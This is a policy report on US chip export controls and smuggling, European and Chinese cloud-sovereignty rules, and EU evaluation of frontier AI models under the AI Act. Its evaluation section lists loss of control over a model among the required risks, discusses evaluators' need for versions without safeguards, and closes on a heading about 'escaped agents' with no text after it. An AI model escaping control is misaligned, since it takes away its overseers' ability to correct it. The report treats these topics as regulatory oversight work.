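- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to US customers for domestic use.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them.
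- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The performance limits seem to have been set with particular products in mind. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919 TPP, only just qualifies, while Nvidia's B200 is far above the limit. The volume condition limits shipments to China as a share of US sales but sets no fixed cap. If Nvidia sold two million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send one million to China.

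The January rule was more lenient toward Chinese companies in China than abroad. Alibaba could get case-by-case review for H200s in Hangzhou, but its subsidiary in Singapore faced a presumption of denial. BIS may have removed this inconsistency in the November rule, which, according to A&O Shearman's summary, extends case-by-case review to companies with Chinese headquarters.

Trump also announced that the US government would receive 25% of H200 sales to China. The government collects this share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips pass through the United States first. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that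 this stop added to Beijing's worry that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but that none had shipped by then. Tencent and Alibaba are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

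ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. These deliveries are a small part of the approved total, but at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H200s could do as much computation in about two months as the largest Chinese training run that Epoch AI has estimated.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 each, far too little for an H200, so most of those chips must have been sold in another period or not yet counted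 as sales, or the 600,000 figure must be too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips are already in China.

Congress may restrict future sales. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill, now called the AI Overwatch Act, that would require licences for some chips, prohibit exports of faster ones to countries of concern, and let Congress block individual licences (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach a revised version to the annual defence bill. Eastland says this version, which was not yet law, would ban sales to China of chips of the B200's generation for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent.

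### Why the chip's designer matters

Most companies that design AI chips pay a foundry to make them and often pay another company to package them, which means mounting the finished silicon with its memory and connections. A foundry may not know how powerful the final product will be, because its contract may forbid it to analyse the design file and the design may not show this anyway. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gives the example of a customer who orders a chip with slightly fewer transistors than the number that would arouse suspicion, then has a packager build it into a product above the control threshold.

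In January 2025 BIS therefore told foundries and packagers to presume that chips made with the most advanced processes are controlled AI chips. They could overcome this presumption if BIS had approved the designer, if the designer counted as "authorised", or if a BIS-approved packager vouched for the chip's specifications. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of certain countries, mostly US allies, and must not be located in China or have a Chinese parent. It must also agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS.

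The November 2026 rule depends even more on who designed the chip. If the designer or its parent is in one of the five newly controlled countries, or in certain others that BIS considers risky, a packager's assurance is generally no longer enough. Foundries and packagers also need a licence to send a controlled AI chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised.

Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised. Suppose a start-up in Tel Aviv designs an AI chip, has a Taiwanese foundry make it, and sells it to a German carmaker. Unless BIS has already approved the start-up, the foundry needs a US licence to ship the chips to Germany. The chip might be harmless and the buyer trustworthy, but the foundry can check the designer's nationality much more easily than how the chip will be used.

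Authorised status is also temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which they can remain authorised for 180 days. If BIS does not process the applications in that time, reliable companies may lose their status.

### Checking where a chip is

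An inspector can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with delivery records, although an American inspector needs the host country's cooperation. It is not necessary to check every chip. If an operator has secretly removed a fraction p of its chips and the inspector checks n at random, then approximately:

probability of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of 10,000 chips are missing, an inspector who checks 100 has a 63% chance of discovering the loss, and one who checks 300 has about a 95% chance. But the inspector learns only where the chips are that day.

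Location checks built into chips could run continuously. One method is to time a chip's replies. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip cannot be farther away than

maximum distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key, since a computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that doesn't answer may be broken, disconnected or smuggled.

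The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

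An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia then announced, a few days before its chief executive testified to the Senate on 3 December, that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though software that works for cooperative customers may not work against a determined smuggler.

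Location evidence can show that a chip has not moved to China, but it cannot rule out use by people in China. A chip in Johor can report its position accurately while training a model for a company in Shanghai. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia asks its cloud partners to cap their Chinese business at 49%, and checking this requires customer records rather than location data.

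The data centre's operator may not have those records if a tenant owns the servers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says operators who provide only the physical infrastructure may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power.

### Diversion cases and the number of smuggled chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. On 23 November 2026 BIS put it and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, which means US suppliers need a licence to supply them. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that the US cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion.

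A significant risk does not prove that chips were re-exported. Johari said in November that he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and asked for the shipping manifests. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in its 2025 investigation. Commerce agents had examined Megaspeed for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, so US officials may know much more than they have published.

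In other cases, US prosecutors charged several people in November 2025 with smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 accused three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. These are allegations until a court decides.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, but one way to estimate the number is to add up known deals. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each (Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). That is at least $800 million, or about 27,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. The total could be several times higher, because the reports include only networks that somebody noticed, and the March indictment alone alleges a larger sum. It could also be lower, because such counts can include deals that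 never went through or count the same chips twice when brokers resell them.

Officials could also compare the number of chips a country imported with the number inspectors can find there. This would catch unknown networks, but small errors matter. If officials estimated that Malaysia had imported 500,000 chips, give or take 5%, they could be off by 25,000 chips, almost as many as the minimum estimate for all eight networks.

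By the low estimate of smuggling, the 880,000 chips that Commerce approved for Chinese buyers outnumber smuggled chips by more than 30 to 1. If that estimate is close to right, licensing decisions could affect China's supply much more than smuggling does. Rounds's bill against smuggling, which the Senate has passed and sent to the House, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information.

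### Malaysia's response

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, so its government lacks a full record of what has arrived. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export high-performance US AI chips or ship them through the country. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* describes this rule as effectively extending US export controls. The permits help catch smugglers who lie on customs forms, but not those who evade customs altogether.

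The government now plans to require data centres to disclose how many chips they import and how much electricity they use. The requirement would cover only chips subject to US export controls. In November, operators had still not given the trade ministry any details about their Chinese customers, partly because most operators have signed confidentiality agreements. The Digital Ministry expects to introduce its own data-centre bill in 2027, well after the US deadline of 17 February for existing providers.

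Malaysia has also told its data centres not to host or serve the seven blacklisted companies. It has good reason to cooperate, since data centres and cloud services made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says that Malaysia will comply and that mostly Western companies run its largest cloud facilities. The bank CIMB estimates that the US rule could lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of current construction.

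### Whether the controls slow China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Kessler similarly defended the H200 policy as a way to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Huawei will find it harder to win over Chinese developers who build their software around Nvidia chips, and Nvidia can spend its Chinese revenue on research. Brian Mast, the Republican who sponsored the licensing bill, replies that these chips will shape "the future of military warfare" and that the United States should not sell them to China for the sake of market share.

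The two sides disagree partly about what holds back Chinese chipmakers. If the chipmakers lack customers, a ban on American chips helps them by increasing demand for theirs. But if they already sell everything they can make, more demand cannot increase their output much until they build new factories, and Chinese AI developers have fewer chips in the meantime.

Chinese AI developers appear to be short of chips. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder told investors in May 2026 that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. He put Huawei's total capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips, shared among all Chinese AI companies, and expected the shortage to last around three years. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's. If these accounts are accurate,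 the controls are slowing Chinese developers.

In the longer run, Huawei can spend its earnings from a protected market on better chips and more factories. How fast it can do so depends partly on its access to foreign chipmaking equipment, which the Match Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would restrict further.

Allowing American sales does not necessarily end Huawei's protected market in China. Washington approved exports of the H200, but Beijing has made Chinese companies seek permission for each purchase and has encouraged them to use domestic chips, so Huawei has kept much of that market. Huang's argument would be stronger if China were trying to buy as many American chips as it could. Hundreds of thousands of H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, so Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage now to build up its own industry.

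## European and Chinese rules on whose cloud and chips may be used at home

The US government worries about what foreigners might do with American technology, while governments that rely on that technology worry that Washington could cut them off or read what they store. The June 2026 directive, which took two Claude models away from every customer within hours, made a cutoff look much less hypothetical.

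The EU depends heavily on American cloud companies. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three non-EU companies hold over 70%. A European Parliament study cited in Digital Magazin's *Cloud* identifies the three as Amazon, Microsoft and Google and puts the European share at 13%. Chinese companies run most of China's cloud market, so China depends on the United States mainly for chips.

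### A US warrant for files in Frankfurt

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, requires cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU law or the law of a member state. The EU's data-protection law has its own rule for personal data. An American cloud company with a data centre in the EU has to obey both the CLOUD Act and the Data Act.

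Suppose a French developer keeps its training logs and the weights of an unreleased model in a Frankfurt data centre owned by an American cloud company. A US prosecutor investigating chip smuggling wants the files.

1. The prosecutor persuades a US judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime, and the judge issues a warrant to the cloud company. The developer may not hear about it.
2. Under the CLOUD Act, the company cannot refuse because the servers are in Germany. It only matters whether the company controls the files. A University of Cologne opinion for the German interior ministry, which Digital Magazin cites, likewise found that US disclosure duties extend to data centres in the EU.
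3. The company turns to Article 32, under which a foreign order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The prosecutor could have used such a treaty and asked the German authorities for help, but chose the faster route of going straight to the company.
4. Without a treaty request, and if disclosure risks breaking EU or national law (by exposing trade secrets, for instance), the company may comply only on three conditions. The US system must require the order to be specific and to explain why it is proportionate. A US court must be able to review the company's objection. That court must also have the power to take account of the interests that EU law protects.
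5. The company can ask the competent national authority whether the order meets these conditions. If the authority says no, or does not answer within a month, EU law lets the company refuse.
6. The company takes its refusal to the US court. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special ground for challenging an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign government has an agreement with Washington under the Act. Britain and Australia have one and the EU does not. The company can still ask the judge to weigh European interests under general legal principles, but the judge may decide against it.

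If the judge insists, the company must either defy a US court or risk a penalty in the EU. Not every warrant will create this conflict. An ordinary criminal warrant may well satisfy Article 32, because it is fairly specific and a court can review it. Secret intelligence orders that cover many targets would be less likely to satisfy it.

The developer could encrypt the files with keys that only it holds, so that the company could hand over only unreadable data. This works well for a backup but less well for a model in use, because the server has to decrypt the weights to run them. Confidential computing can protect the weights while they run, if it works as intended.

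### The EU's stalled certificate and France's SecNumCloud

The EU first tried to deal with foreign legal access to cloud data through cybersecurity certification. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, published a draft certification scheme for cloud services (EUCS) in December 2020. Later drafts required providers seeking the highest level of certification to have their headquarters in the EU and be immune from foreign law. France supported this, but the Netherlands and several other countries objected that it would exclude American services they relied on. A 2024 draft dropped these requirements, and France objected. The Commission has not adopted the scheme and now proposes to resume work on it as a purely technical certificate and deal with foreign control separately.

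France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud, which since 2022 has been open only to providers headquartered in the EU. No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24% of the provider, and non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. A 2024 French law requires state bodies that put especially sensitive data in a commercial cloud to protect it from foreign authorities, and SecNumCloud is the usual way to show that a service provides this protection.

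SecNumCloud restricts who owns and runs a service, but not where its software comes from. In December 2025 ANSSI qualified S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales. S3NS runs Google's cloud software in French data centres. Google does not operate the servers, so a US warrant addressed to it should produce little data. S3NS still depends on Google for new versions of the software.

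### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, and it is not yet law. On 11 November the European Parliament's two rapporteurs, the members who lead its work on the bill, presented a draft report. This is not Parliament's final position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). National ministers took note of a progress report on 1 December, according to TASR's *Ministerstvo*, but have not agreed a position either. As drafted, the Act would apply one year after entering into force.

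Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* finds that the proposal uses "sovereign" or "sovereignty" 72 times without defining either. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) instead set out four "Union assurance levels". The last column of the table gives the share of public-sector data or workloads that the Commission expects at each level, according to Digital Magazin and Mondaq.

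| Level | Main requirements | Can a foreign-controlled company qualify? | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, equipment and data in the EU | Usually | 70% |
| 2 | Staff also in the EU; outside audit; protection against foreign access and shutdown | Yes, with safeguards | 20% |
| 3 | Staff also EU citizens | Only from countries the Commission has recognised | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control over the development of the software | No | 1% |

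Public bodies would have to use at least level 1. Those whose work helps preserve public order, in fields such as defence, policing, energy and health, would need level 2, 3 or 4, depending on a risk assessment by their government. They could make an exception if no recognised service were suitable or if the cost were disproportionate. If the assessment required them to change providers, they would have at most 12 months to do so.

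Even level 1 would exclude some foreign companies. A provider under foreign control must guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products within 48 hours. Alibaba's European cloud subsidiary therefore apparently could not qualify for level 1, even to host a town library's website.

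American companies should meet level 1 easily. At level 2 they would have to show that the US government could not obtain customers' data, interrupt the service or make them apply US sanctions that EU law does not recognise. An American parent company cannot realistically promise to disobey a US court, so it would need to structure its European business so that it could not comply with such an order. The law firm William Fry expects that this may require significant ring-fencing of European operations.

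For level 3, the Commission could recognise a foreign country only if, among other things, its government could not force providers to degrade or interrupt their services and any government access to data was compatible with Article 32 of the Data Act. The country would also have to keep its own market open to EU providers. William Fry considers this level closed in practice to a US company acting alone, because of the CLOUD Act. The June directive would be another obstacle. However, Digital Magazin reports that the German news site netzpolitik.org thinks the proposal still leaves American companies a way to qualify. The Commission would decide which countries qualify and could come under heavy pressure to be generous.

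If the Commission's expectations are right, American companies could still compete for about 90% of public-sector data, provided they passed the level 2 audit. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report with Zuzanna Warso, Irion (2026) argues that the Act is therefore more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. The Commission's own purchases are also small so far. In April 2026 it awarded four sovereign-cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, according to The News' *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty*, which cites Reuters. That is an average of at most €30 million a year, roughly the cost of renting 2,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each.

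The authority in a provider's home member state would decide which level its service had reached, which the rapporteurs warn could lead to "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing". Other member states would have 60 days to object, and the Commission could settle disputes, but a lenient authority might still attract providers. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the rapporteurs also want a fixed list of which sectors need which level. They would have private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and banking, assess whether their most important activities need levels 2 to 4.

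### AI gigafactories

The EU is also trying to gain custody of more compute. In February 2025 the Commission announced AI gigafactories, which are publicly supported data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each for training frontier models. The formal call opened on 30 July 2026 and is meant to raise €20 billion from the EU, member states and private investors, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The Commission does not seem to have chosen any sites yet.

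Running at 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month. A European owner could decide who used the chips, and no American cloud provider could cut off access to them.

But the chips would almost certainly be American. Mayer Brown reports that the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. If the €20 billion were split evenly among five sites, each would get €4 billion, and chips at an assumed $30,000 each would use about two thirds of that.

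Most EU countries can currently import these chips without a US licence, but the US Commerce Secretary can extend the licence requirement to more countries. The 2025 diffusion rule would have capped imports by member states such as Poland. Renting more than 758 of a gigafactory's 100,000 H100s to a Chinese company would also require a US licence.

The purpose of the gigafactories has also become less clear. Digital Magazin reports that the Commission is shifting its attention from frontier models to industrial uses of AI. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. Industrial models often take much less computation to train, although running them for thousands of companies could still use much of a gigafactory's capacity.

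The Cloud and AI Development Act would speed up permits for data centres in general, aiming to triple EU capacity in five to seven years. It would not restrict who may build them. The European Pirate Party warns that this could strengthen large American companies, which would own the new capacity even though it was in Europe.

### Foreign clouds and foreign chips in China

China restricted foreign clouds long before the EU considered it. Renting out servers there requires a telecommunications licence that foreign-owned companies generally cannot get, so Amazon and Microsoft work through Chinese partners. Sinnet runs Amazon's services in Beijing, NWCD runs them in Ningxia, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's. The partners hold the licences, and the American companies supply the technology. In 2017 Amazon also sold Sinnet some of the equipment. Since 2024 a pilot scheme has allowed wholly foreign-owned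 data centres in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan, but Chinese companies still hold most of the market. The research firm Canalys estimated that Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent alone had about 60% of it in early 2025.

The US warrant in the earlier example would be much less useful if the French developer's files were in Ningxia. A Chinese company would control them, and China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. The rule is simpler and stricter than Article 32, because the provider does not have to assess the foreign legal system. But it does not protect the developer from Chinese authorities.

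Beijing has been slower to exclude foreign chips, probably because it needed them. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. China does not seem to have published this guidance, so its exact terms are uncertain. It is also unclear how strictly officials apply it now.

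For private companies, Beijing has relied on pressure and subsidies. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. That year the regulator also reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. Some local governments reportedly halved the electricity bills of data centres that used domestic chips, which tend to need more power for the same work. The requirement to seek permission for each H200 purchase is another form of pressure.

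It is unclear how far this has reduced China's dependence. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, but he was arguing against US export controls at the time. Figures from the research firm IDC, reported by Reuters in 2026, suggest that Nvidia supplied about 55% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025 and Chinese companies about 41%. These figures measure the number of chips rather than their computing power, and they include months before some of the restrictions. Chinese chips also depend partly on foreign technology, since Huawei has relied on foreign memory and Chinese foundries still use foreign machines.

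### Local ownership with foreign components

Local ownership gives a government more control but does not end the government's dependence on foreign suppliers. Suppose a French-owned company runs an AI assistant for a ministry in Lyon. The building, servers and staff are French, but the chips are Nvidia's, the cloud software is American and the open-weight model comes from abroad.

Using a non-American operator protects the ministry from the most immediate threats. A US court has no American company to serve with a warrant, and the US government cannot cut off the service the same day by ordering the provider to suspend the account. Putting an American company's servers in Lyon would not provide this protection, although it would let French authorities inspect or seize the machines.

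The US government could still ban software updates. The assistant would keep running, but after some months without security fixes it might be unsafe to connect it to anything important. Similarly, after the US blacklisted Huawei in 2019, phones the company had already sold kept working, but its new models could not come with Google's apps. A ban on chips would take effect even more slowly, because the ministry's existing chips could run for years, though it could not easily add more or replace them.

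Model licences are a smaller problem for security, since copies of the weights continue to work whatever the licence terms. But a law-abiding ministry would not want to breach a licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, did not give companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, even in data centres they owned.

Local ownership would therefore mainly give the ministry more time to find a replacement, months or years instead of hours. This is a large improvement for a hospital or a tax office, but only if a replacement exists or someone can build one.

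The Cloud and AI Development Act would address part of this problem. Providers at levels 2 and 3 would have to list their software components, block remote features in foreign software that could disrupt the service, and have a plan for replacing a supplier that failed or faced foreign restrictions. Outsiders would also audit the source code of foreign components that matter for security. Blocking harmful updates is hard because providers also need to install useful ones quickly.

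Level 4 is much stricter. No foreign company could have effective control over the development of the software, so a service like S3NS would presumably fail. Hardware is "outside of the scope" of all four levels, so even a level 4 cloud could apparently use Nvidia chips. But those chips need drivers and firmware, which Nvidia develops, and the proposal does not make clear whether these count as software. On a strict reading they do, and no AI service that used the chips could reach level 4. If auditors instead treated them as part of the hardware, a level 4 cloud could depend on code from a US company.

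China's guidance on state-funded data centres deals with hardware directly, but it leaves Chinese developers with fewer good chips. The EU has no equivalent of Huawei, so it could not copy the guidance today without giving up most of its plans for AI.

### Cost and trade objections

ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that a study by the think tank ECIPE estimated the cost of the Cloud and AI Development Act at €115 billion over ten years. The Commission's upper estimate was €18 billion. Much of the difference is the cost of rewriting software that customers designed for American clouds.

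CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. Private companies would bear up to €80 billion of the total, most of it only if the Commission used its power to extend the rules to sectors such as banking and energy. Without that extension, about €35 billion would remain, still nearly twice the Commission's upper estimate.

The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) shows that the Commission's internal reviewers also had doubts and rejected the impact assessment twice. The second time, they found that it left out transition costs and that the benefits "appear to be over-estimated". They approved a third version but still wanted its total to reflect migration costs properly. This supports the claim that the Commission underestimated the costs, though not ECIPE's particular figure.

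Supporters can reply that dependence also has a cost, which is merely harder to see until something goes wrong. Suppose a sudden loss of American cloud services would cost the EU's public sector €100 billion and the Act would prevent half of that damage. At €3.5 billion a year, the Act would pay for itself if the annual chance of such a cut-off were above

3.5 ÷ 50 = 7%

That seems high for a complete cut-off, but the figures for the damage and the share prevented are both invented for this calculation. If the damage were ten times as large, a chance of 0.7% would be enough. The Act would also have benefits that the calculation leaves out, such as protecting data from foreign warrants.

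CCIA Europe also calls the rules on ownership and staff nationality discriminatory and wants technical safeguards instead. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that such objections come mostly from outside the EU. Technical safeguards are a reasonable alternative where they work, and encryption can sometimes protect data better than European ownership can. But they cannot stop a government from ordering a company to end its service.

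The proposal bases its stricter levels on "public order", probably because the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement allows exceptions to protect it. This justification is much stronger for a police database than for a library website, which would also need a recognised provider. The Commission can also point out that the United States makes similar distinctions. In July 2025 the Pentagon stopped Microsoft from using engineers in China to support Defense Department cloud systems.

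European opinion is broadly favourable but cautious. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators that could gain from the Act, supports it but asks for "ambitious but proportionate sovereignty requirements". Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said after the December meeting that the aim was to strengthen Europe's ability to act independently while keeping the single market open, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). The EU also has a practical reason for caution, since the United States is the country most likely to retaliate against the rules and supplies the chips the EU needs for its gigafactories.

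## Evaluating the most capable models in three jurisdictions

A government can keep its data on local servers and still not know what the models running there can do. The EU, the United States and China each have a way to find out. In the EU, developers must look for risks of large-scale harm, usually once the computation used to train a model passes a threshold. US officials test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks if its developer brings it to them. Chinese regulators assess services meant for the public, mainly for forbidden content.

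### The EU's 10^25 presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, a systemic risk is specific to highly capable models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

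Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can gain this status in two ways. It qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission could therefore still designate a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, particularly if thousands of European businesses use it.

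A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. The run takes about 73 days and passes the 10^25 threshold on the fifteenth. The developer knows the planned total on the first day, so its deadline falls before the model crosses the threshold. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* shows that the Commission can designate the model even if the developer doesn't notify it.

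The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The Commission's guidelines require the provider's argument to rest on what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). For example, a provider might show that its model writes fluent advertising copy but does badly at programming and biology. Doing so would require test results, so a provider has to evaluate its model even to argue that the evaluation duties should not apply.

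### What developers test for under Article 55

The developer does most of the testing. Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider to evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft.

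The Act does not describe the tests. The Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, fills in the procedure:

1. The signatory identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
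2. It works out how each harm could come about, for instance which steps of making a pathogen a novice cannot manage alone.
3. It tests the model on those steps, trying hard to bring out its full abilities.
4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with limits that it set in advance, leaving a margin for error.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, or holds the model back.
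6. It describes all this in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the market.

Setting the limits in advance is the most useful part of this procedure, because a company that has already spent heavily on a model can easily persuade itself that the risk is acceptable. However, each company writes its own limits, so two developers with identical results on a biology test could make opposite decisions about release without either breaking the Code.

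Signatories must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified evaluators are hard to find because few organisations can run these tests, and many of those depend on developers for access or money. The European Commission says the AI Office has been working on requirements for evaluators' qualifications and independence.

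In November the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as how much compute they used and how their models scored. The groups argued that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This criticism is fair, because a regulator cannot tell from a well-written report whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous skill.

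### The Commission's powers since August

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself. It normally starts by requesting documents and information. Its AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* allows the office to appoint independent experts and request access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

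Access to source code may not give evaluators what they need most, which is a version of the model without safeguards. If an evaluator has only the public API and the model refuses a request, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether a dangerous ability is absent or merely blocked. Testing a version without safeguards would make this much clearer. The wording is probably broad enough to cover such a version, but a provider could dispute whether it is "appropriate" to hand one over.

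If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with more than €500 million in turnover, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

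Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 outside scientists advises them, and the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays the German site Heise. Forty people can read reports from about ten leading developers, but they would struggle to test all those developers' models in depth, since each developer may release several a year.

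### The first requests and the escaped agents

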